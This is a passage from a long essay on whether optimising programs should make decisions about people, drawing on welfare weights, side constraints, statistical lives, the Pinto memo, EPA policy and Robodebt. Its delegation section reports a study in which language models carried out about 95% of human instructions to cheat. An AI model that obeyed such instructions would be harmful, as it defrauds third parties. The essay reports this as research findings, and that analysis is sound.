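The proposal requires much more information than ordinary training does. Schools keep records of who passed, but hardly any record what passing was worth to each student. A developer who guesses at u could easily end up with another bad proxy, but the guess would at least be written down where others can dispute it. Rosenfeld and Xu also compare their approach with *fairness constraints*, a common remedy in machine learning that requires a program to treat groups alike in some respect. These constraints can equalise a benefit between groups, but they do nothing to increase the total.

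### Income weights in US regulation

The US government briefly tried welfare weights. Circular A-4, a guide from the White House budget office, explains how federal agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations. The 2003 version relies on willingness to pay. In November 2023 the office replaced it with a version that gave agencies new options for studying who gains and who loses. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these options, which was to weight people's gains and losses by their marginal utility of income.

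The new guide applied to proposed regulations from 1 March 2024. That year, Food and Drug Administration staff worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. One of them describes it in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025), which argues for bringing weights back.

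According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the Trump administration withdrew the 2023 guide in February 2025 and the 2003 version came back into force. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also revoked the 2023 version of a related guide for federal programmes and restored the 1992 version.

Accounts from late 2026 suggest that the weights have not returned. In October of that year, Leiserson wrote in *Reforming regulation* that the required analysis treats one person's gain from a transfer as cancelling another's loss. His example is tax avoidance by large partnerships. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against this avoidance, which it expected to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration later moved to reverse part of the initiative, it found only one material economic effect, a saving of $163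 million in compliance costs, because it counted any lost tax revenue as a transfer and therefore as zero.

Leiserson proposes exempting tax and benefit rules from the requirement. In November, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quoted him and his colleague Kathleen Bryant making the same case. Another solution would be to use welfare weights, which would count a dollar moving from a rich person to a poor one as a gain. Britain's equivalent guide, the Green Book, does provide for weights.

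### Can anyone compare well-being?

All of this assumes that a dollar does more good for Sam than for Ruth. Many economists have doubted that anyone can know this. Manski notes that Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that adding one person's utility to another's seemed to make no sense, but that by 1978 he was prepared to assume measures of individual satisfaction as a basis for social choices. The Kaldor-Hicks tests were meant to avoid comparing one person's utility with another's. Clifford Hildreth replied in 1953 that anyone who wants to judge more than Pareto improvements must compare people somehow, and that the only choice is which comparisons to make.

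Hildreth's reply is convincing when applied to an allocator. The clinic has one dose, so any rule that awards it puts one patient's gain ahead of another's. Giving every dollar the same weight also makes this comparison, because it treats Ruth's spare dollar as equal to Sam's last one. A weight of ten may still be wrong for these two people, since Ruth may have an expensive illness and Sam may care very little about money. But a program that makes thousands of decisions needs weights that are roughly right on average, and weighting every dollar equally is very unlikely to achieve that.

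The evidence is weakest for the people humanitarian agencies serve. Researchers know little about the marginal utility of income at the extremes, so analysts stop adjusting the weights beyond certain income thresholds. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) paper calls these thresholds "an arbitrary choice" and acknowledges that they sometimes make a noticeable difference when costs or benefits fall mainly on the richest or the poorest. For an agency feeding destitute families, nearly every recipient may fall below the lowest threshold. Those recipients would all have the same weight, so the weights would not help the agency decide which of them to feed first.

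### Who chooses the weights?

Manski raises a different worry, that economists sometimes choose a welfare function because it justifies a policy they already favour, which lets them present advocacy as science. For example, income tax researchers have decided for themselves how much priority to give poorer people, rather than basing it on evidence of what the public wants.

Climate economics provides his clearest case. Analysts must choose a *discount rate*, which sets how much less a dollar of damage counts if it occurs in a century rather than today. The rate works like a welfare weight on future people. In 2007 Nicholas Stern used a fairly low rate and concluded that governments should cut emissions fast. William Nordhaus used a fairly high one and recommended cutting them slowly.

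Critics saw something similar in the 2023 guide. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Safeguarding Objective and Evidence-Based Principles for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023), the centre's director, Susan Dudley, said parts of the draft seemed designed to steer results toward the administration's preferences. Shapiro, who is much less hostile to the guide, agrees in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that its changes generally made regulations look better. But his remark covers several changes, including a lower discount rate, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

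Manski wants economists to keep using welfare functions, which he thinks make analysis coherent. He cites Paul Samuelson's view that economists can legitimately work out the consequences of a value judgement whether or not they share it. An analyst can therefore report results under several sets of weights. In the bus example, each weight is the ratio of $40,000 to income, raised to some power. The Hill wins for any power below about 0.44, the Centre wins between about 0.44 and 1.16, and the Docks wins above that. A city council that sees these results can tell how much the choice of route depends on the weights and debate them directly.

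Weighting every dollar equally has one advantage, which is that it leaves nothing to adjust. An analyst who can change the exponent in the weighting formula after seeing the results can often get the answer they want. An accountable body could guard against this by fixing the weights in advance and applying them to every decision. Circular A-4 came closer to that than most private systems do, but the 2023 version was in use for less than a year before a new administration withdrew it. Friedman's argument about unelected managers implies that a company has even less authority than a government to set its own weights.

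Asking the public would only partly help. People disagree about how to trade one person's gain against another's, and Manski points out that somebody would still have to decide how to combine their answers. Many people also care about things that income weights leave out, such as whether officials followed a fair procedure.

Weights also don't guarantee protection for any particular person. Suppose the Hill route had 1,400 riders instead of 100. Its total under the priority weights would rise to 201,600, and the bus would go there instead. That may be reasonable for a bus, but the same arithmetic applies to a factory that would make life slightly more convenient for everyone except one person, whom its fumes would kill. Enough small conveniences will outweigh that person's death, whatever finite weight the designer gives it.

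## The case for harms that no gain may buy

People who hold the third position object to that last calculation. If a factory's fumes would kill a neighbour, they think nobody should add up small conveniences to see whether they outweigh her death. The owners may pursue profit, or welfare, but only in ways that don't kill her. A side constraint like this removes some options before the optimiser ranks the rest, however high the removed options would have scored.

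Philosophers have defended such limits on several grounds, and these don't all protect the same people.

### Dignity and the separateness of persons

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity. He held that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while people have a dignity that nothing can match, because they can govern themselves by moral reasons. In the waste-site example, a Kantian would object as much to valuing a poor worker's life at $40 million as at $40,000. Kant also held that nobody may use a person merely as a means. This clearly forbids killing someone for their organs, but how it applies to the factory is less clear, because the neighbour's death is a by-product and the owners don't use her for anything.

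Rawls's argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) fits the factory case better. He argued that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person. Someone may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the relief. When the fumes kill one neighbour and thousands of others live slightly more comfortably, nobody experiences both the loss and the gain. Philosophers call this idea the *separateness of persons*.

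The American philosopher Robert Nozick drew a stricter conclusion from it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which introduced the term "side constraint". He distinguished obeying a constraint from minimising how often people break it. A security program that minimises assaults would commit one assault to prevent two, but one with a side constraint against assault would not. Refusing can look irrational, since more people end up hurt. Nozick replied that the victim is not a resource for the other two, and that the three do not form a larger being whose gains make up for the victim's loss. He left open whether a constraint should give way to avert a catastrophe.

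Nozick's constraints protect people against force, theft and fraud, but give them no claim to be helped. They would forbid the tyrant to take Derek's book, and probably forbid the plant to foul the river without the villagers' agreement, but they would allow the clinic to sell its dose to Patient A while Patient B dies. Someone who wants to forbid that sale needs an argument about which goods money should distribute.

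### Goods that should not go to the highest bidder

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that different goods call for different rules of distribution. Medical care should go to the sick, and punishment to the guilty. It is unjust to use money to buy things outside its own sphere, which is why societies forbid the sale of votes and verdicts. He cited an American law of 1863 that let drafted men pay $300 to avoid serving in the Civil War, leaving the danger to those who couldn't raise the money. He also discussed how safety laws partly block "desperate exchanges", such as taking a dangerous job because there is no other.

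Walzer relied on each society's understanding of what its goods are for, which is a problem where people disagree or where the shared understanding is unjust. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), the philosopher Debra Satz offers tests that depend less on local opinion. A market is suspect if people in it know little about what they are trading, if some of them are desperate, if it leads to terrible outcomes for individuals, or if it undermines their standing as equals. The clinic's auction is suspect on at least two of these grounds, since B is desperate and losing will probably kill him. Satz doesn't think every suspect market should be banned, because a ban can leave desperate people worse off. In that case it may be better to regulate the trade or give them other ways to meet their needs.

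In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel separates an objection about fairness from one about corruption. The fairness objection is that poor people may agree to a sale because they have little choice, so it would disappear if everyone had enough money. The corruption objection is that buying some things changes or degrades them. This objection would remain, since even people with equal wealth can't buy friendship from each other.

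Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) examines more closely why a common scale may not exist. Anderson argues that using tools, admiring paintings, loving one's children and respecting strangers are different ways of valuing. Respecting strangers means accepting limits on what one does to them, and has little to do with wanting more of anything. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a related problem for AI developers, who usually represent a person's values with a single number. This assumes a rate of exchange between any two values, which the person may not have. One alternative they mention is to keep several objectives separate. A scheduling program could then report profit and injuries separately, but someone would still have to choose between a more profitable schedule and a safer one.

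### A penalty and a cap

Designers often try to protect people by adding a penalty for harm to the objective, but an optimiser will still cause the harm whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Sandel discusses a similar effect in a study of Israeli day-care centres. When the centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, because they now treated lateness as a service they could buy.

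Suppose a program sets the pace of work in a warehouse. A faster pace would add $5,000 in profit and 0.02 expected injuries a day, or about one injury every 50 days. If the program maximises profit minus $100,000 per expected injury, it chooses the faster pace, because the extra profit exceeds the $2,000 penalty by $3,000. If it instead maximises profit subject to a cap that holds expected injuries at their present level, it cannot speed up. The more profit is at stake, the more injuries the penalty rule allows, while the cap stays the same.

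| Extra daily profit from the faster pace | Score after the penalty | Choice under the penalty | Choice under the cap | Price per injury that the cap implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$1,000 | Keep the old pace | Keep the old pace | $50,000 |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | Speed up | Keep the old pace | $250,000 |
| $20,000 | $18,000 | Speed up | Keep the old pace | $1,000,000 |

Raising the penalty to $300,000 would stop the program at a profit of $5,000 but not at $20,000. For any finite penalty, a large enough profit would outweigh it.

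Caps also have weaknesses. A cap treats every schedule within the limit as equally acceptable, so if one schedule reaches the cap and another causes half as many injuries but earns a dollar less, the program chooses the first. A penalty would count the avoided injuries in the second schedule's favor. A cap of zero would close the warehouse, because every pace carries some risk. A designer may therefore want both a cap to forbid the worst options and a penalty to reduce injuries below the cap.

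### Does the implied price defeat the view?

An economist could reply that the cap is only a price on injuries that the designer has declined to state. Relaxing it by 0.02 injuries would earn the company $5,000, or $250,000 per injury. This is the *shadow price* of the constraint, the rate at which the best achievable score rises as the limit loosens. Any penalty above $250,000 per injury would have produced the same decision.

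The last column of the table resolves much of this. The shadow price rises from $50,000 to $1 million as the faster pace becomes more profitable, although nobody's view of injuries has changed. A penalty is a valuation that the designer feeds into the program, whereas the shadow price is an output that measures how much money the company is turning down. Similarly, a judge doesn't raise her price by refusing a $1 million bribe after refusing one of $10,000.

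The economist has a better argument when there are several caps. Suppose meeting the cap at one warehouse costs $250,000 per injury prevented, while at another warehouse the company could prevent injuries for $50,000 each. Allowing one more injury at the first would save enough to prevent five at the second, so by keeping both caps the company lets four more people get hurt. Nozick's reply, that workers at the first site are not a resource for those at the second, is strong if the company must deliberately injure someone, but much weaker if it is dividing a safety budget among people who all face small risks. The company can also tighten the second cap, where safety is cheap, without loosening the first. The shadow prices are useful even to someone who refuses to treat them as the worth of an injury, because they show where more safety would cost least.

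### Everyday policy already trades lives for money

Defenders of side constraints still have to explain how high a cap should be, and that question leads to the most serious objection to their view. In 1974, Congress limited speeds on American highways to 55 miles per hour to save fuel, which also reduced deaths. It repealed the limit in 1995, allowing drivers to travel faster even though more of them would die. Drug regators approve painkillers that will kill a few of the millions who take them. If no gain in money or convenience could justify a death, governments would have to close the roads and withdraw many common medicines.

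Officials who have to make these choices use the *value of a statistical life*. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, define it as what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If 100,000 people would pay an average of $10 each to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, they would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $1 million. Economists estimate the figure from surveys, the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, and spending on products such as safer cars and bicycle helmets. Hubbell and Krupnick, both economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, insist that it is not the value of a human life. The $1 million in the example is based on what people would pay to avoid a small risk, not on what they would accept in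 exchange for their lives.

Anderson doubts that such choices reveal even this much. A man who takes a dangerous job to feed his children may feel he has no alternative, and his wage then reflects his duties to them more than how he values his own safety.

In *Wasting Away in Paretoville*, a reply to Sunstein's article on willingness to pay, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2007) object that asking people what they would pay for cleaner air assumes they must buy their safety. Officials could just as well ask what polluters would pay for permission to pollute, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between the two questions. As with the villagers and the river, the choice can greatly change the result. Someone who would pay only $10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk might refuse $100 to accept one, which would put the value above $10 million instead of at $1 million. Dworkin's charge of circularity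 therefore applies here too.

Still, none of this tells a highway department how many guardrails to build. It needs some way to set risk against cost.

### Identified and statistical victims

Contractualists try to provide one without adding up gains across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Each person objects on their own behalf, so a million minor complaints don't add up to a large one. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, trapped in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. No viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his, so the station must rescue him, however many people are watching.

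This seems to forbid roads as well, because a person who dies in a crash has a far stronger complaint than anyone who would have had a slower journey without them. The usual answer is to judge a policy by each person's prospects when it begins, an approach called *ex ante* contractualism. At that point nearly everybody gains a lot from travel and faces a small risk, so even those who will later die have reason to accept the policy. This resembles Posner's argument about drivers and insurance, and it doesn't work for the villagers downstream of the plant for the same reason.

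The approach also explains why people feel a special duty to identified victims. Suppose a mining company can spend $1 million either on rescuing one trapped miner or on ventilation that would lower the risk of death for each of 1,000 miners by 0.3 percentage points. The ventilation would save three lives on average, so anyone who maximises expected lives saved would choose it. An ex ante contractualist would rescue the trapped miner, who otherwise faces near-certain death, because each of the other miners would forgo only a 0.3-point reduction in risk.

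Critics find this hard to accept. The three extra deaths will be as real as the first, and it seems odd for people to lose protection just because nobody yet knows their names. Scanlon at first denied that a complaint is weaker when the harm is unlikely. He thought people could accept a risky activity if whoever ran it took reasonable precautions, but deciding which precautions are reasonable requires considering their cost.

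A second difficulty is that, if we judge a plan only by each person's prospects at the start, a lottery that picks one person in a million for a fatal medical experiment might be acceptable to everyone if the knowledge would help them all enough. Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), answers that each stage of a plan must be justifiable to each person at that time, and that nobody could justify the experiment to the person the lottery has picked.

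Better prediction by an automated system can turn a statistical victim into an identified one. Suppose 200 people work in the warehouse. If the 0.02 expected injuries are spread evenly among them, each faces an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a day. If the program's records show that nearly all the risk falls on one woman with a damaged back, she faces about 1 in 50. The total is the same, so a cap on total injuries would allow both cases or neither. A designer who takes the separateness of persons seriously would limit each worker's risk instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods for AI more generally, and would have the people affected agree on norms suited to each system's role.

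### The Pinto memo

The best-known attempt to price deaths in industry is a Ford memorandum on fuel leaks and fires. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprints part of the memo, including the figures.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
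| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

In the popular story, Ford knew that the fuel tank of its small car, the Pinto, could burst in a rear-end collision, but left the tank alone after calculating that paying for the burned victims would be cheaper than an $11 repair. A business-school teaching case from AGSM gives the figures, then states that Ford decided "on this analysis" not to modify the Pinto.

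The legal scholar Gary Schwartz challenged this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to the litigation blog Overlawyered, he found that the memo concerned American cars in general, dealt with rollovers instead of rear-end collisions, and did not consider what Ford might owe in lawsuits. Even the heading that Mother Jones printed refers to a rollover test. According to Wikipedia, Ford staff wrote the analysis in 1973 for the federal road-safety regulator, to oppose a stricter fuel-system rule, and based the values for deaths and injuries on the regulator's own.

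The correction doesn't clear Ford of blame over the Pinto. A California jury awarded heavy punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who was badly burned in a Pinto fire. The trial judge cut them to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that award in 1981, according to EBSCO. The court found evidence that Ford's managers had put off cheap fixes to save money.

But the correction changes the moral question. In the popular story, a company hides a known defect, keeps the savings and leaves its customers with the danger. A contractualist would condemn that whatever the costs and benefits. The actual memo is about a rule for every new vehicle. Buyers would presumably pay the $11 in higher prices, and each would avoid roughly a 1-in-69,000 chance of a fatal fire and an equal chance of serious burns. Comparing costs with benefits is reasonable for such a rule, as it is for guardrails.

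The memo's conclusion can still be challenged because it depends on valuing each death at $200,000. AGSM's breakdown of that figure includes $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral. Most of the rest is lost future productivity, much like the earnings measure in the World Bank memo. With the other figures unchanged, the repair would have been worth making at any value above about $690,000 per death. US agencies now use more than $10 million, well above that threshold even after allowing for inflation since 1973. The memo's calculation therefore included the deaths but valued them too low.

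### When an agency stops pricing lives

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published new limits on pollution from gas turbines. In the accompanying *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency announced that it would stop assigning a money value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, both of which cause early deaths. When EPA tightened the national standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits.

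The EPA argued that its old figures had given the public a false sense of precision. Analysts often used a national average benefit per ton of pollution, although a ton does more harm near a city than in a desert, and the effects of low concentrations are harder to establish. The agency promised to keep counting tons of pollution until it trusts its models enough to estimate benefits in dollars again. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), business groups also complained that regulators gave too much weight to the benefits of cutting fine particles when they set limits on other pollutants such as mercury.

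Hubbell and Krupnick accept that the estimates are uncertain but reply that EPA has long published ranges and sensitivity tests, which outside scientists reviewed. Costs are uncertain too, and the agency kept stating those in dollars. They also argue that lives saved by incidental cuts in other pollutants still count as benefits. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built its software for estimating health benefits, so he is defending his own work, but the point about costs is hard to dispute.

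In the turbine study, EPA estimates that the rule will save industry between $34 million and $87 million at a 3 per cent discount rate. The agency reports nitrogen oxide pollution in tons and mentions premature death only when describing what the pollutants do. The rule itself probably affects few lives, since the agency's yearly figures to 2032 add up to a net change of between 765 fewer tons and 220 more. The change in method matters more because EPA can apply it to larger rules. An opinion piece, Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), lists later cases involving vehicles, coal and oil power plants, and wood products. Modelling in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, co-authored by Hubbell, attributes 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050 to finalised and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power-plant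 standards. For the power-plant repeal alone, it puts the lost health benefits at more than double EPA's estimate of the savings.

Lee Zeldin, who runs EPA, responded that the agency "will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits" (ABC News, 2026). That is possible in principle. A presidential order that EPA cites in the turbine study calls hard-to-quantify benefits "essential to consider", and a human official can read a paragraph about early deaths and give it weight. But the official has no estimate of how many deaths to weigh against the $87 million. An optimiser whose objective has no term for deaths gives them no weight at all, exactly as if the designer had set the penalty at zero.

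A decision can take account of a life without pricing it if a side constraint protects that life. The Clean Air Act comes close to imposing such a constraint in American law. It requires EPA to set national limits for common pollutants at a level that protects public health, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the agency may not weigh costs when it does so. Opponents of the 2024 limit on fine particles think this requirement can demand the impossible. Shapiro and Burrus, in *Amicus Brief*, object that wildfires produce 44 per cent of the pollution nationwide and that many places cannot comply.

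The turbine rule comes under a different part of the Act, which requires EPA to consider cost. The national limits also don't prevent all harm. Hubbell and Krupnick cite repeated scientific reviews that found no safe threshold for fine particles, so some people die from air that meets the standard. EPA is now examining whether to treat health effects below the limits separately from those above. If it decides to leave out the effects below the limits, the limits won't rule out those deaths and EPA won't assign them a monetary value either.

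## The case against handing the decision to an optimiser

All three positions so far let a program make the final choice, but they differ over what it should maximise and within which limits. Suppose the clinic adopts the best of their suggestions, so that its program ignores bids and maximises expected deaths avoided. Another single dose arrives, which would cut Patient C's risk of death by 70 percentage points and another patient's by 71. The program gives it to the other patient, and C dies. Her daughter asks who decided and why one percentage point settled it, and the staff can only tell her that the program ranked the patients.

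People who hold the fourth position think the daughter has a grievance even if the program chose well. Some believe that a person who can give reasons and take the blame should make a decision like this. Others argue, more practically, that delegation tends to spoil even an objective that was good at the start. Versions of both ideas existed before computers.

### Calculation and need

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished two ways an economy can be rational. *Formal rationality* is the extent to which people can and do calculate their economic decisions in numbers. *Substantive rationality* is the extent to which the economy provides for people, judged by some ultimate value such as equality or the relief of need. Weber thought that accounting in money was the most formally rational method available. He also pointed out that production then follows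 the wants of people who can pay, so an economy can become more formally rational without providing for people any better.

The clinic's table of four uses for its treatment room was a small example of this. Anyone could check the arithmetic in every row, and the patients with infected wounds ranked last under two of the three objectives.

Weber wrote that bureaucracy at its most developed works "without regard for persons". Officials apply the same rules to a duke as to a farmhand, which is fairer but excludes everything the rules leave out. An optimiser takes both effects further, because it can't be bribed and can't take account of anything its data have no field for. This does not prove that delegation is wrong, since a designer can make need the objective, but it does mean that precise figures are not evidence that anyone's needs are being met.

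### Rationing without admitting it

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt separated the decision about how much of a scarce lifesaving good to provide from the decision about who gets it. A society that calls life priceless cannot comfortably announce that it bought 100 dialysis machines for 300 patients because more would have cost too much. So it tends to set the quantity in a budget that few people read, and then to choose the patients in a way that makes the shortage look unavoidable.

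Calabresi and Bobbitt described several ways of choosing, including markets, lotteries, accountable officials, and bodies like juries that don't have to explain their decisions. Each violates some value society holds, so when the violation becomes too obvious, society switches to another method. American dialysis followed this pattern. In the early 1960s a centre in Seattle let an anonymous committee of seven choose which patients to treat, based on factors such as income, dependants and churchgoing. A magazine article about the committee caused an outcry, and in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. British doctors in the same period often told older patients that dialysis wouldn't suit them, and many of those patients never learned that there was a shortage.

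An optimiser could make this kind of evasion harder, because somebody has to write down what it maximises. But if nobody publishes the objective, officials can present a choice about whose life to save as the output of a medical score. A clever way of ranking patients may also distract people from asking why there are so few machines. Calabresi and Bobbitt objected to the dishonesty of hidden rationing, but they thought openness does harm too, because a society that openly puts a price on lives weakens its belief that they are priceless.

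### Who answers for it?

Applicants have a harder time knowing whom to blame for a refusal when a program makes the decision instead of a clerk. The designer chose the objective, a contractor trained the model, an agency bought it and a clerk passed on the result, so each can truthfully point to the others.

A legislature could deal with part of this by making the agency liable for what its software does. But liability applies after the event, and people may behave worse when they give orders from a distance. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a dice game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They showed 597 Americans ten rolls on a screen and paid them 1 to 6 cents per roll, according to the number they reported. Honest reporting earned 35 cents, and claiming ten sixes earned 60.

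Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to let a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how those participants instructed it.

| Method of reporting | What the participant chose | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | The number to report for each roll | 95% |
| Rules | The number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Training data | One of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
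| Goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to tell the program to report a six when the die showed a one, whereas a participant with the dial could ask for more profit without stating the lie. A second experiment, with 801 people, let those offered a program choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

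The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only one as honest. Participants who turned it at random would have chosen that setting about 14 per cent of the time, so indifference may explain some of the drop in honesty, but it could explain all of it only if nearly everyone chose at random. The stakes were also tiny, and only the researchers lost money.

In a third experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people. How people give instructions therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine receives them. People can also use human agents as cover for selfishness. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, which reports a more encouraging result from a different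 game, describes an earlier experiment in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to pick human agents who would give the least away.

The larger difference was that language models obeyed more often than people did. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat outright, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95 per cent in the dice game and about 60 per cent in a second game, where cheating on a tax took money from the Red Cross. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban added to the end of the user's instructions, while milder reminders about honesty often failed.

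These results apply directly to an employer who sets a target. "Maximise profit" is the setting at the end of the dial, and a manager who would never give an order to cheat injured customers can choose it without feeling guilty. Some human staff will probably balk at what the target requires. Replacing them with a program removes people who might have refused, even if nobody intends that.

### Contesting a decision

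Even where someone is answerable, a person harmed by a decision needs a way to show that it was wrong. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that this requires an explanation, access to the data and the details of the model, and somebody with the power to correct mistakes. They examined eight programs that make important decisions about people and found that none seemed to meet these requirements adequately. One was COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants cannot challenge the data used to score them.

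Agencies have a financial reason to neglect explanations and appeals, since both take staff and agencies usually buy these programs to save on staff. Wang and colleagues blame a lack of adequate ways to contest decisions for a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and the cabinet eventually resigned.

### Robodebt

Something similar happened in Australia, on a larger scale. The Department of Human Services devised a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare as far back as 2010. The government adopted the scheme as a budget measure in 2015, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission that later investigated it. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year by hand. LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, reports that by Christmas 2016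 the government was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week.

The scheme relied on *income averaging*. The tax office had people's annual incomes, but benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the income for every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and drew a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, when she earned nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 in a fortnight. (The figures are invented.) She received exactly what she was due. Averaging spreads her $26,000 evenly over the year, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, which would have entitled her to only $50. The program calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of those 13 fortnights and bills her $5,850.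 To escape the debt, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

Under Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). In 2020 the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. About 45 per cent of the people in the class action received less than $100 in compensation, SBS News reported. The commission found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", a verdict quoted by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

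Nobody stood to profit from the scheme. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner Catherine Holmes described public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". A false debt that someone pays adds as much to total savings as a real one, while checking debts costs money and reduces the number of notices. Measured by savings and the number of notices, the careless scheme looked better than a careful one would have, at least until the courts became involved.

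Robodebt is an imperfect example of an optimiser going wrong. The software applied one fixed rule and did not search for the best option, so if anyone was optimising, it was the officials. The rule was also inaccurate and unlawful, so better legal advice might have prevented the harm without any change of objective. The scheme does provide strong and discouraging evidence about contestability. Some people appealed, and tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the department could lose those cases one at a time and go on using the method. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview written for APRA, Australia's financial regulator, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government nevertheless kept the scheme until November 2019.

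### When the metric takes over

Holmes also remarked on how little thought anyone had given to the effect on welfare recipients. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a theory of how institutions come to overlook such effects. A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and their surroundings offer a simplified version of one of those values, usually a number. *Value capture* happens when they adopt that version unchanged and it comes to dominate their decisions.

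His opening example is a couple on a long European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because they had not yet reached the daily step count on their Fitbits. Institutions also fixate on metrics. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, and the committee behind it issued a long report on how much the ranking left out. Governments mostly ignored the report and became intensely concerned with their rank, although no reward depended on it.

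This problem differs from choosing a bad proxy. Suppose a job centre installs a program that recommends whatever gets people into work within 30 days. At first the staff treat this as a rough stand-in for helping people find jobs that suit them. They check on their clients after a year and override the program when it pushes a trained nurse into a warehouse. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy and has no objection to it. A few years later the staff still say that they want to find people suitable work, but they judge their success by the 30-day figure and no longer notice when a nurse ends up in the wrong job. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because the metric now determines how the staff apply a value that they still sincerely profess.

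Value capture also has benefits, and Nguyen doesn't think it is always wrong. A clear number motivates people, and others can easily understand a decision based on it. But large institutions choose measures they can collect and compare everywhere, so people who adopt those measures lose the chance to adjust their values to their own circumstances.

His examples involve people and institutions rather than automated decisions, and a committee using a league table can make the same mistake. Automation probably makes the problem worse, because a program applies the metric to every case and staff get less practice in judging cases. Still, the argument supports regular review by people who remember what the metric was for, but doesn't justify removing the program.

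### Who chooses the objective?

Review of this kind helps only if the reviewers can change the objective, and in most companies the owners hold that power. In *The Political Economy of AI* (2024), the economist Maximilian Kasy says he thinks this is the central problem. He argues that AI systems maximise a single measurable objective, but people want different things, so almost any system creates winners and losers. Making the system more accurate doesn't settle whose interests it should serve.

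He illustrates this with hiring. A firm's program uses an applicant's characteristics, X, to decide whether to hire them. The decision, h(X), is 1 if the program hires the applicant and 0 if not. Y is what the worker would add to profits before wages, and c is the wage. The program maximises the average of h(X) × (Y − c), so it hires everyone whose predicted Y is at least c.

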